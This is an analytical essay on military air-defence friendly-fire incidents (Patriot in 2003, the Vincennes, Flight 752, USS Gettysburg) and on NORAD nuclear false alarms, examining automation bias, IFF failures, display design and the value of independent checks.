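According to Central Command's official summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a battery mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's command centre. The centre also designated the flight path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front made the same identification and concluded that it and the unit it was defending were the targets. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

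Hawley gives a different and more troubling account of that order. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, said, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he either didn't know or forgot under pressure. When his order moved the first launcher from standby to ready, it fired.

Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter who had been embedded with the battalion before the invasion, described the display more fully in *Blue On Blue* (2004). His account of the shootdown relied largely on unnamed sources. They told him that the screen of Echo Battery, the unit that fired, showed a highly credible ballistic missile, unlike any false track the soldiers had seen. The display also gave a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on Echo's own position.

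These details must have made the threat seem more real, but they added little evidence that a missile existed. A computer can calculate launch and impact points by extending a track backwards and forwards along an arc, so both points are false if the track is false.

The main display did not show the target's speed. According to Riggs, the crew could have pressed a tab to see whether it was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but the Patriot missiles launched before anyone could check.

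The speed might not have revealed the mistake. Central Command said that the batteries had detected White's aircraft and mislabelled it, in which case the speed should have looked wrong for a missile. Hawley wrote in 2017 that electromagnetic interference had produced the track and that there was no ballistic missile. On this account, the interceptor reached the predicted position, switched on its seeker to look for a missile, and found the F/A-18 instead. A track produced by interference could have had any speed, including a missile's.

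Events farther south favour Central Command's version. Riggs's sources said that operators at another battery, about 100 miles south of Echo, saw the label on the lead F/A-18, White's companion, change from unknown to ballistic missile. The officers there had orders to launch, but they had more time than Echo and held their fire after examining the flight data. Recordings are unlikely to settle the question because none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

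### Why agreement between the batteries proved little

Two batteries and a command centre had agreed, in what appeared to be three separate judgments. Central Command found that the matching reports had made the operators "increasingly confident" that they were all seeing the same hostile missile.

The command centre was working from one battery's report, and both batteries used Patriot radars and software, so they could easily share the same error. The second battery's operators may also have accepted their own system's label more readily if they knew that the command centre was already treating the object as a missile.

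Interference would have made the agreement even weaker evidence. John Pike of GlobalSecurity.org, a research organisation, told Riggs that every radar was reporting a separate track and that this could confuse the computer. Hawley doesn't specify whether nearby Patriot radars were causing the interference. If they were, another battery would have added a possible source of false tracks as well as another reading. A report from a different kind of sensor, such as a radar aircraft that had followed the F/A-18 since its departure, would have been an independent check.

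### What the investigators blamed

Several investigations followed the three-week war and looked at different parts of the problem. The RAF inquiry listed eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado. Five concerned Patriot: the classification criteria, the rules for engaging anti-radiation missiles, firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation, and its IFF procedures. The other three were the Tornado's IFF fault, the routing of aircraft, and misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF. Ivor Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the loss had no single cause.

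Central Command's announcement on the same day put more weight on the British equipment. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that, according to officials, the failure of the Tornado's IFF had caused the misidentification. Investigators found no negligence by the Patriot crew, who had followed the rules of engagement. The fact that the crew shot down a friendly aircraft while following those rules is good evidence that the rules were inadequate, as the RAF inquiry said.

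The Defense Science Board reviewed the whole campaign and found three shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence systems shared far less information than people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not a war with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. With about 60 fire units watching 41,000 flights, Patriot radars would have had friendly aircraft in view millions of times, so even a very rare failure was likely to occur.

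The Army Research Laboratory's investigation began with an email from Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas. He asked how soldiers could be vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom". He also wanted to know how Patriot units had reached a point where such accidents were almost inevitable. Hawley and his colleagues spent much of 2004 reading the inquiries' documents, interviewing people and watching crews train.

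The team gave two main causes. It called the first "undisciplined automation", meaning that designers had automated whatever they could without due regard for the effect on the crew. Operators were left to catch the software's mistakes, and nobody checked whether they could. Operational tests had repeatedly shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but developers assumed that operators would compensate, and training didn't cover the errors.

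The second cause was "automation misuse", specifically automation bias among the crews. Hawley traced this to the 1991 Gulf War, when the Army came to trust Patriot because of its apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles. The Army then cut training and put less experienced soldiers at the consoles. Its own board of inquiry later criticised "rote drills" and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training.

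Hawley has a stake in this explanation, because he had warned the Army in 1992 about using Patriot's automatic mode and the shootdowns proved him right. But he wrote his working paper 11 years before the accidents, so he can't have fitted his theory to them. A senior warrant officer on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war.

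### Comparing the explanations

Flawed classification is the most likely cause of both fatal engagements, since the crews would have had no reason to fire if the software hadn't labelled the tracks as missiles. But Riggs reported hundreds of false missile tracks during the deployment, and only two friendly aircraft were shot down. In Kuwait before the invasion, he was watching a crew with a missile symbol on their screen when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting at them not to shoot. Soldiers told him they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. The day after White's death, Echo Battery's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and was authorised to fire, but its officers held back because they no longer trusted the system.

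Missing equipment explains the Tornado shootdown much better than the F/A-18 shootdown. The battery in Kuwait that shot down the Tornado was cut off from the wider air picture and lacked the Mode 1 codes. The batteries near Karbala involved in the F/A-18 shootdown could communicate, but they passed the mistake from one unit to the next, and everyone became surer of it. A better network would therefore have helped the battery in Kuwait, but it would have helped those near Karbala only if it had brought in information from a source other than Patriot.

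The RAF inquiry called the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado "fully trained", while the Army's board thought Patriot crews' training was far too limited. Both can be right, because the soldiers had met a standard that didn't cover false alarms. More of the same training wouldn't have helped much. Even Raytheon's trainer in Kuwait couldn't get the system to reproduce the false tracks for practice.

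Excessive trust fits the first shootdown better than the second. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had learned to trust the label and had no good way to check it. Before the F/A-18 was lost, however, soldiers and commanders already doubted the system. Soldiers had seen false tracks for weeks, and commanders had taken launchers off ready status because they wanted a second look. According to Riggs, one soldier wondered whether the first real Iraqi missile was real. On 2 April, the tactical director seems not to have known what his own order would do, and a more sceptical officer could have given the same order.

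The investigators also disagreed about how much the tactical director could have done. Hawley says that an Army board recommended formally reprimanding the director for not stopping the engagement after launch, a criticism Hawley considered hindsight. The Washington Post quoted Central Command as saying that no disciplinary action was warranted. Perhaps the Army rejected the board's advice. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but the published summary didn't list the procedures, so this finding is hard to interpret.

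Another explanation, which usually gets too little attention, is that people knew about the errors and didn't tell those who needed to know. According to an internal Army report obtained by Pike's organisation, a Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. White's father told Riggs that the Army hadn't warned pilots that Patriot radars were showing friendly aircraft as missiles. The Army could have shared both facts without rewriting any software. Crews would then have had a better idea of how often the label was wrong, and planners could have kept aircraft farther from the batteries.

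The first of Hawley's two causes explains more of the evidence. Designers left operators to catch errors, but operators often lacked the time or information to do so. The standby arrangement was meant to restore human control, but the automatic mode defeated that attempt. Operators' trust in the system mattered too, but blaming it alone would imply that suspicious crews would have avoided the shootdowns.

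### Patriot and Aegis

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compared the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, a shipboard system of radars, computers and missiles. The two weapons are similarly automated, but they described the Army as biased towards the system and the Navy as biased towards the human. This difference suggests that technology alone does not determine how far crews rely on automation.

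Kahn and colleagues attributed the difference to doctrine, training, certification and other choices an organisation makes about a machine after buying it. Hawley likewise attributed much of the crews' behaviour in 2003 to what commanders had taught and rewarded. This explanation implies that an army can change how its crews rely on a system without replacing it.

The Navy's approach has its own risks. The Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and Kahn and colleagues used Aegis as a case in which bias against the automation did harm. They concluded that an organisation can reduce automation bias and still have accidents, especially when people are under stress.

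The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of policy, though, because the circumstances also differed. An Aegis cruiser has a combat information centre, while a Patriot battery had, in the words of one assessment Hawley cites, "two people inside a van". A service can leave more of the decision to its operators when there are more of them and they have more information. The Army seems to have reached this conclusion itself. Hawley describes its plan to add a fire coordination centre, similar in concept to the centre on an Aegis cruiser, to the battalion command post. The new centre might take over firing decisions from the van, but the Army first had to show that this would make identification more accurate without using up the few seconds available.

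### What changed and what did not

The quickest and bluntest change came after White's death, when the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley thought this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get approval. But Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

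Engineers later replaced the improvised standby arrangement with a control called Weapon Safe. Hawley explained in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that the control requires operators to consent explicitly before Patriot can engage a track. An order to prepare the launchers would no longer be enough to start a launch. The Army also added oversight to the chain of firing decisions and included incidents like those of 2003 in its training.

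The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF exchange with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning come on for every type of IFF failure.

In 2006 the Army tested a version of Patriot with new software meant to correct many of the problems seen in Iraq, along with the proposed fire coordination centre. Simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, dropped tracks and lost network connections were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley's 2007 report. The soldiers had completed their training without reaching the required level of performance, so the test couldn't show clearly whether the errors came from the new design or from crews who weren't ready to use it.

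Hawley's team had demonstrated a course built around repeated practice on difficult cases with expert instructors. By 2011, units could obtain the extra training equipment, but the Army had done little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part. The Pentagon's director of operational testing had meanwhile found that Patriot required more expertise than Army training provided.

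By 2017, Hawley credited the Army with accepting that Patriot is not always right, which he thought might be its most important change. But the Army had not substantially lengthened training, had added most of the new material to old courses, and still moved operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

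## Other air-defence shootdowns: Vincennes, Flight 752 and Gettysburg

Patriot's software mislabelled friendly aircraft, but a crew can also shoot down the wrong aircraft when the computer's data are right. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system had been recording the airliner's height correctly.

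Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with Iran's air force. The Vincennes was then fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. About seven minutes passed between the first radar detection and the decision to fire, and Captain Will Rogers had known of the aircraft as a possible threat for less than four of those minutes.

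### What Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

The crew's recollections of the aircraft did not match the tapes, which show that the airliner climbed steadily from take-off until the first missile hit it at 13,500 feet. Its IFF set answered with the code 6760 and only in Mode 3, which both civil and military aircraft use.

| Item | What a crew member recalled | What the tapes recorded |
|---|---|---|
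| Height at 15 nautical miles | 7,700 feet | 11,000 feet |
| Height at 10 nautical miles | 7,800 feet | about 12,950 feet |
| Speed shortly before launch | 445 knots | about 380 knots |
| IFF replies | Mode 2, code 1100, and Mode 3, code 6675 | Mode 3, code 6760 |

Captain Rogers was told the wrong height by voice. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who followed air tracks at a console, called out that the aircraft was descending whenever there was a gap in talk on the internal circuit. Towards the end he was reportedly yelling. An officer beside Rogers passed the warning on without checking his own readout. The officer testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

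Other members of the crew were meanwhile reading out the correct height. Radio warnings from the Vincennes to the aircraft gave its height as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000, which showed that it was climbing. The ship's data link was also sending correct heights to other vessels, including a report of 12,500 feet in the minute of the launch.

Fogarty couldn't fully explain the false reports of a descent. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who expects an attack unconsciously distorts new information to fit that expectation. Fogarty also thought that the coordinator might have confused height with range on his readout, or called out only ranges, which others took for heights. Either mistake would explain the reports, because the range of an approaching aircraft always falls. One memory of 7,800 feet came from the aircraft's actual fall to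 the sea, when it passed through that height about half a minute after the missile hit it.

Three other operators supported the coordinator, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they might not have reached their conclusion independently. People who share a noisy voice circuit can easily misremember numbers they heard from each other as their own readings.

The airliner was climbing inside its normal corridor, but that evening the Vincennes sent a written report describing an aircraft at 7,800 feet and descending. Crowe said in his first public account that it was diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet and was outside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

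### How an airliner became an F-14

The crew believed they faced an F-14 fighter largely because of a separate IFF display, which wasn't tied to the track an operator had selected. The U.S. Department of Defense investigation reconstructed the mistake from the console records. The identification supervisor selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. As the track moved towards the ship, the IFF display stayed set to pick up replies from around the airfield, because an operator had to change that setting by hand.

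The weather made this worse by trapping radio signals in a layer of air near the sea, so they travelled much farther than usual. A military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could therefore have answered the ship's interrogation. The display showed Mode 2, code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, and the supervisor took this to be the airliner's reply. The main computer, which attached IFF replies to tracks, never held a Mode 2 reply for the airliner.

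The supervisor announced an F-14, and another crew member typed that label next to the track on the ship's large screens. The label would have seemed like confirmation to anyone who looked up afterwards, although it only repeated the supervisor's announcement.

Even before this, the track carried the label "unknown assumed enemy". An operator had entered the label under a standing order that applied to every aircraft coming from Iran, so it contained no information about this one. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, ordered that guidance corrected after the shootdown.

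The four large screens, each 42 inches square, also showed a track's position, course and speed but not its current altitude, which was the most useful fact. To find that, an operator had to select the track and read a number from a small console display that also listed range, bearing, speed and several other values. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, the operator had to compare successive readings. Rogers usually left the small display to operators who had more practice with it, and his own large screen was showing the gunboats.

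Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider putting altitude on the large screens and making the IFF setting follow the selected track. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. These changes would have spared the crew steps they had to remember under fire.

### Did the crew reject a correct identification?

In their CSET study, Kahn and colleagues wrote that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing after take-off. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) go further in *What is Human in Judgment?*, writing that the crew rejected the system's correct identification of an airliner. They use the case to show how harmful algorithm aversion can be.

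The investigation supports the part about the climb but not the part about the identification. Crowe wrote that Aegis "was never advertised" as able to identify the type of aircraft it tracked, and that this remained a matter for human judgment. The radar operators couldn't tell how large the object was. People supplied both of the identities the track is known to have carried, "unknown assumed enemy" and "F-14". The Mode 3 reply was consistent with an airliner but didn't prove the track was one, since Iranian military aircraft also used that mode.

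Aegis therefore gave the crew accurate data but no "airliner" label that they could have rejected. Several people didn't look at the data or didn't take it in. They also trusted another machine's output, the stray Mode 2 reply, too much. This looks more like inattention and misplaced trust than algorithm aversion, so the case is weak evidence that people generally tend to overrule good software.

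Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the Aegis computer. This is probably the strongest point for Kahn and colleagues' reading. But Fogarty was judging what a captain might have inferred from the data, and the system itself had not produced that inference.

### Would the right height have saved the airliner?

The senior officers disagreed about the importance of the last report of a rapid descent. Crist thought it "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked. He also thought the F-14 label made little difference, since the captain would have treated an unidentified aircraft from Iran in much the same way.

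Crist's view seems better supported, because most of the other evidence couldn't distinguish a fighter from an airliner. The aircraft didn't answer warnings on the military distress frequency, but the force's briefing had told ships that neither Iranians nor commercial aircraft would answer there. Its pilots could have heard the warnings on the civil emergency frequency, but Fogarty thought they were probably too busy after take-off to monitor it. Locking a fire-control radar onto the aircraft didn't help identify it, because airliners normally carry no equipment to detect such radar. The ship picked up no radar signals from the aircraft, but a fighter can fly with its radar off, and an airliner's weather radar would have been hard to detect from that angle.

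Each of these signs had a likelihood ratio close to 1, in the sense used earlier for second alarms. Even several together added little, though to a frightened crew they must have seemed like mounting evidence. The sign that the crew got wrong, height, was more informative. Fogarty called it one of the most useful indicators for establishing that an aircraft had no hostile intent.

Before the gunfight began, an aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas was also more likely to be an airliner than an F-14. Ten civilian flights were scheduled from there that day, while F-14s had flown one patrol a day over the previous eight days. But the airliner was 27 minutes late, and Iranian fighters had taken off during a naval battle in April, so a departure during the gunfight was more suspicious than usual. The crews' experience was also misleading. American ships in the area had issued 150 challenges over the previous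 month, and only two were to commercial aircraft, although more than 1,700 commercial flights crossed the region in a week. Ships mostly challenged aircraft that already looked military, so a crew judging from past challenges would expect almost any aircraft it challenged to be military.

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft. Its captain noted a height of 11,000 feet, judged the aircraft no threat to his ship and turned his attention elsewhere. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as a commercial flight and telling their superior, who didn't remember being told. The comparison with the Vincennes isn't quite fair, because the Sides wasn't in a gunfight and the airliner wasn't flying towards it. But it does show that the aircraft could be identified correctly from the available signals.

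An officer on the Vincennes suggested that answer too, standing up and calling out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. Nobody appears to have settled the question before Rogers turned the firing key about three minutes later.

### Flight 752 and the wrong reference angle

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after take-off, killing all 176 people aboard. Hours earlier Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq, and its air-defence crews were expecting retaliation. Iran denied responsibility for three days before admitting that its Revolutionary Guards had shot down the aircraft.

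Iran's civil aviation authority attributed the mistaken shootdown of Flight 752 mainly to a misaligned mobile launcher. According to its account, published in full in March 2021, the crew didn't realign the launcher's heading correctly after moving it, which left an error of more than 100 degrees. The operator therefore saw the departing airliner as a target approaching from a different direction. His report of it didn't reach the command centre, and he fired without the required approval.

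A launcher's radar measures direction relative to the vehicle that carries it. To place a target on a map, the system adds the vehicle's heading. If the vehicle faces east and the radar detects a target 30 degrees to the right of its nose, the target's compass bearing is 90 + 30, or 120 degrees. If the system has the wrong heading, every bearing it calculates is wrong by the same amount.

Suppose the error is 100 degrees clockwise. (The following figures are an illustration, not data from the crash.) An airliner is 10 kilometres south-east of the launcher, on a bearing of 140 degrees, and is flying north-west on a course of 310 degrees. The screen puts it on a bearing of 240 degrees, to the south-west, flying north-east on a course of 50 degrees. Its displayed position is about 15 kilometres from its real one. The general formula for this gap is

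2 × r × sin(θ ÷ 2),

where *r* is the distance from the launcher to the target and *θ* is the error in the heading. At 20 kilometres the gap would be about 31 kilometres.

The picture nevertheless looks consistent, because the error rotates everything around the launcher by the same angle. Distances, speeds and the target's height stay the same. If the aircraft's real course would take it within 1.7 kilometres of the launcher, the displayed course would too. Two aircraft on the screen stay the correct distance apart. The track moves smoothly, with no jump to suggest a fault.

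Weapons can work normally in this condition, and a missile can hit an aircraft that the map shows in the wrong place. The launcher steers the missile towards the target using the same radar, so an error shared by the missile's and target's measured positions largely cancels out.

The error shifts the airliner's track on the map but leaves the airport and the civil air routes in their correct places. An operator who would have recognised an aircraft climbing out from the runway instead sees one appear over open country. To detect the error, the crew would need something with a known position, such as a surveyed landmark, an airliner reporting its own location, or a track from another radar. Watching the screen more closely wouldn't reveal it, and neither would a second screen fed by the same launcher. A working link to the command centre might have provided the necessary check, if the centre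 had noticed that it had no aircraft where the operator reported one.

Canada, which lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents in the crash, didn't consider Iran's account sufficient. Its Transportation Safety Board objected that Iran had offered no detailed explanation or evidence of the underlying reasons for the launch. Iran had also, in effect, investigated its own armed forces. A forensic team appointed by the Canadian government concluded in June 2021 that the operator had probably mistaken the airliner for a threat, and found no evidence of premeditation. But it blamed senior civil and military authorities for creating the danger, particularly by leaving the airspace open to airliners while air-defence units were on high alert.

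The geometry supports the Canadian objections. A heading error can explain why the aircraft seemed to come from the wrong place, but it can't make a climbing airliner appear to fly like a cruise missile, because it doesn't change the aircraft's apparent height or speed. Nor does it explain why a unit could go on alert without anyone checking its radar picture against a known point. The misalignment may well have happened, but on its own it explains only one of the things that had to go wrong.

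### Gettysburg and the missing friendly replies

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18F over the Red Sea. The jet belonged to the USS Harry S. Truman, the aircraft carrier the cruiser was protecting. It had been on a refuelling mission, and the weapon was reportedly an SM-2, a later version of the missile the Vincennes fired, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. The Gettysburg also nearly hit a second F/A-18. The first crew ejected and suffered no serious harm. The second crew stayed in their aircraft, though the investigation found that ejecting would have been justified, Breaking Defense (2025) reported.

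Many friendly aircraft were returning to the carrier at the time, and the equipment for recognising them was unreliable. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* quotes the investigation's finding of "numerous losses" of Link 16 in the hours and days before the engagement. Link 16 is the radio network through which American ships and aircraft share tracks and positions. When it drops out, a ship's crew loses some of the reports showing where friendly aircraft are.

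The cruiser's crew also described several faults in IFF. Old replies stayed on the screen, and replies in Mode 5, the encrypted successor to Mode 4, sometimes didn't appear. Some replies didn't match up with tracks from the Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network that combines radar measurements from several ships and aircraft. The operator might then see a track with no friendly reply attached, even if the aircraft had answered correctly and the ship had received the answer.

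A missing friendly reply is much weaker evidence that a track is hostile when the equipment often loses replies. Suppose that enemy missiles never give a friendly reply, and that the ship fails to display the replies of 5 percent of friendly aircraft. A missing reply is then 20 times as likely to come from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. If faults hide 40 percent of friendly replies, it is only 2.5 times as likely. With ten friendly aircraft in the air for every missile, the chance that a track with no reply is a missile falls from 67 percent to 20 percent. These rates are hypothetical; as far as the published accounts show, the investigation gave none. The screen would look the same in both cases, so the crew would have to remember how badly the equipment had been working and give a missing reply less weight.

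The Navy's public explanation is mostly about people. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes both the misidentification and the decision to engage partly to too few opportunities for the cruiser and the carrier group to train together, a lack of cohesion in the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" among the cruiser's crew. "Forceful backup" is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior seems about to make a mistake. On the Vincennes, an officer called out "possible COMAIR", but nobody pressed the point.

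That summary doesn't mention faulty equipment. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), an account of the full 152-page investigation, describes failed equipment and rushed training as part of a long pattern behind the shootdown. The Navy has a code word for a suspected friendly-fire attack, "Bittersweet", but commanders saw what was about to happen too late to use it.

Both explanations are probably needed. Because the crew knew their equipment was faulty, they needed a stronger reason to fire on a track without a friendly reply than a crew whose equipment worked. Joint training might have taught them how aircraft returning to the Truman normally looked on their screens. But the faults removed much of the evidence that a well-trained crew would have used. A sailor who suspects a mistake is also easier to ignore when there is no friendly symbol to point to.

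### Ding's argument about procurement and software

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in his Texas National Security Review article *Machine Failing* that research on military accidents concentrates too much on the people and organisations operating a system when it fails. His cases include the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns. He traces much of the danger to how armed forces bought the systems and how contractors wrote the software years earlier.

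Ding mainly criticises a method of development in which officials fix the requirements at the start and engineers then design, build and test the product in sequence. Operators would notice awkward displays and misleading functions, but they may not use the system until most of the design is finished and changes have become expensive, so the flaws survive. He recommends getting feedback from operators early and repeatedly.

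The U.S. Department of Defense report on the Vincennes shootdown called the performance of Aegis excellent and said that it "functioned as designed". Yet the design kept altitude off the large screens and allowed the IFF display to show signals from one place while the operator was looking at an aircraft in another. Realistic trials with ordinary crews near a busy airport might have exposed both problems. Fogarty noted that the Navy had designed its tools for telling friendly from hostile aircraft mainly for use in the open ocean.

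Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* described an early leak of the findings as blaming the operators. But Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci then promised to change the displays and introduce psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. If better displays could have made the same sailors less likely to make the mistake, the original displays were part of the cause.

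Ding's explanation also accounts for errors by competent people. Hawley likewise put much of the blame for the Patriot shootdowns on the system's designers. More training can help a crew work around a bad display, but they have to remember the workaround in every engagement, whereas designers need to fix the display only once.

The argument explains less well why some crews fired when others didn't. The correct height was available on the Vincennes's consoles, but the officer advising the captain chose to rely on his colleagues. Better software wouldn't have prevented the gunfight or changed the standing order that labelled every aircraft from Iran as an assumed enemy. The argument also has a selection problem, because the armed forces bought many systems in this slow, sequential way, including plenty that never shot down the wrong aircraft. Showing how much this method raises the risk would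 require comparing accident rates across systems developed in different ways, which is difficult because such accidents are so rare.

Flight 752 and the Gettysburg case support Ding only in part. If Iran's account is right, the launcher's crew skipped a procedure or did it wrong, but a safer design might have kept the launcher off alert until they had checked its heading against a known point. On the Gettysburg, the mismatch between IFF replies and shared tracks looks like a problem of getting separately developed systems to work together, which is the kind of fault Ding's approach would predict, but the lack of joint training wasn't a software problem. Ding's account is most useful for explaining why these errors were easy to make, while the investigations better explain why nobody stopped them in time.

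## False alarms in nuclear warning systems

In November 1979, June 1980 and September 1983, screens in American or Soviet warning centres showed nuclear missiles in flight when there were none. Each time the staff doubted the screens, and neither country fired. In the first two cases, the American staff could compare the screens with sensors unaffected by the error, a check that the crews in the shootdowns mostly lacked. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in 1983, had much less information for judging the alarm.

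Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, explained that in the American network, satellites detected the heat of a burning rocket motor and ground radars then tracked the missile. A satellite might register something hot on the ground as a launch, but a radar would have nothing to track. An intercontinental missile took about 30 minutes to arrive, and a missile fired from a submarine took less.

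The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters in Colorado, analysed the data and sent its results to three other command posts: the Pentagon's command centre, that centre's backup, and the post of Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers. The satellites and the main radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles also sent their data straight to all four posts, so staff could compare NORAD's results with what those sensors were detecting.

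Officers at the four posts held a conference whenever a detection needed explaining. In the 18 months to June 1980 they held 3,703 routine conferences and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Hart and Goldwater counted only four cases that went to the next level, a threat assessment conference with senior officers. Nobody had ever convened the third level, which would have included the president.

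### Test data on the live screen

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's display showed a mass attack that included more than 200 missiles launched from submarines. A test scenario had entered the live system, as Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Jimmy Carter in a report attached to the White House memorandum *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). NORAD staff couldn't immediately tell the scenario from a real attack, perhaps because it had been written to resemble one. The warning also appeared at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon, but this wasn't independent confirmation, because their screens were repeating the output of NORAD's computer.

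Within a minute, staff at both places had noticed that the sensors didn't support the warning. The satellites showed no launches, the radars showed no submarine missiles, and both systems were working normally. Officers also reviewed the raw satellite data and checked with the radar sites, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Knowing that the sensors were working mattered because a broken radar would also have shown no missiles.

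Brown wrote that the staff had conclusively judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the first test data to NORAD's formal assessment. Either time would have been short enough for an intercontinental missile attack, but could have taken up much of the warning time for an attack from a submarine close to the coast.

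The political situation was a weaker check on the warning. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes some of the early scepticism to low tension between the two countries, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, describes relations as already strained. Even calm relations only make an attack less likely, and the warning system existed partly to detect a surprise attack.

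NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Daryl Kimball (2019) of the Arms Control Association wrote that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear forces. Brown's account seems more reliable on this point, because he was writing within two weeks of the alarm to a president who could easily have checked.

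Newspapers blamed a false alarm at NORAD on someone loading the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because NORAD was testing software on its main computers when the simulated attack "inexplicably" reached the live display. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators couldn't reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, the computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for money for a separate test computer and been refused. After the alarm, the Air Force installed a separate test facility for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO.

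Brown had assured Carter that the alarm couldn't recur, because nobody would connect the test computer again without warning everyone concerned. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that test data passed as real on 5 March 1980 and again the next day. On 6 March, users recognised the mistake at once because NORAD had told them all about the test 72 hours earlier and had an open telephone line to them.

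### A faulty circuit and changing numbers

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's screen showed two missiles launched from submarines. *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memorandum from Brown to Carter, reports that the count quickly jumped to 200 and was 2,020 six minutes after the first display. After 12 minutes, the Pentagon's screen showed 200, then 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly all landed already.

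NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty circuit in the equipment that prepared these messages replaced some zeros with twos. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and stayed correct. NORAD's staff had no display of the outgoing messages, so when Strategic Air Command telephoned, they could only answer that they saw no missiles.

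Hart and Goldwater reported that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, for three reasons:

- The sensors had detected nothing.
- The numbers didn't develop as they would in a real attack.
- The command posts were seeing different numbers.

Only the sensors provided a fully independent check, because they would have shown nothing whatever the fault did to the messages. The posts disagreed partly by luck, since the fault altered each post's messages at random. If it had put the same 2 in every message, the posts would have shown the same false count, much as the Patriot batteries showed the same false missile. It was also lucky that the numbers kept changing, because a steady, realistic count wouldn't have given that clue.

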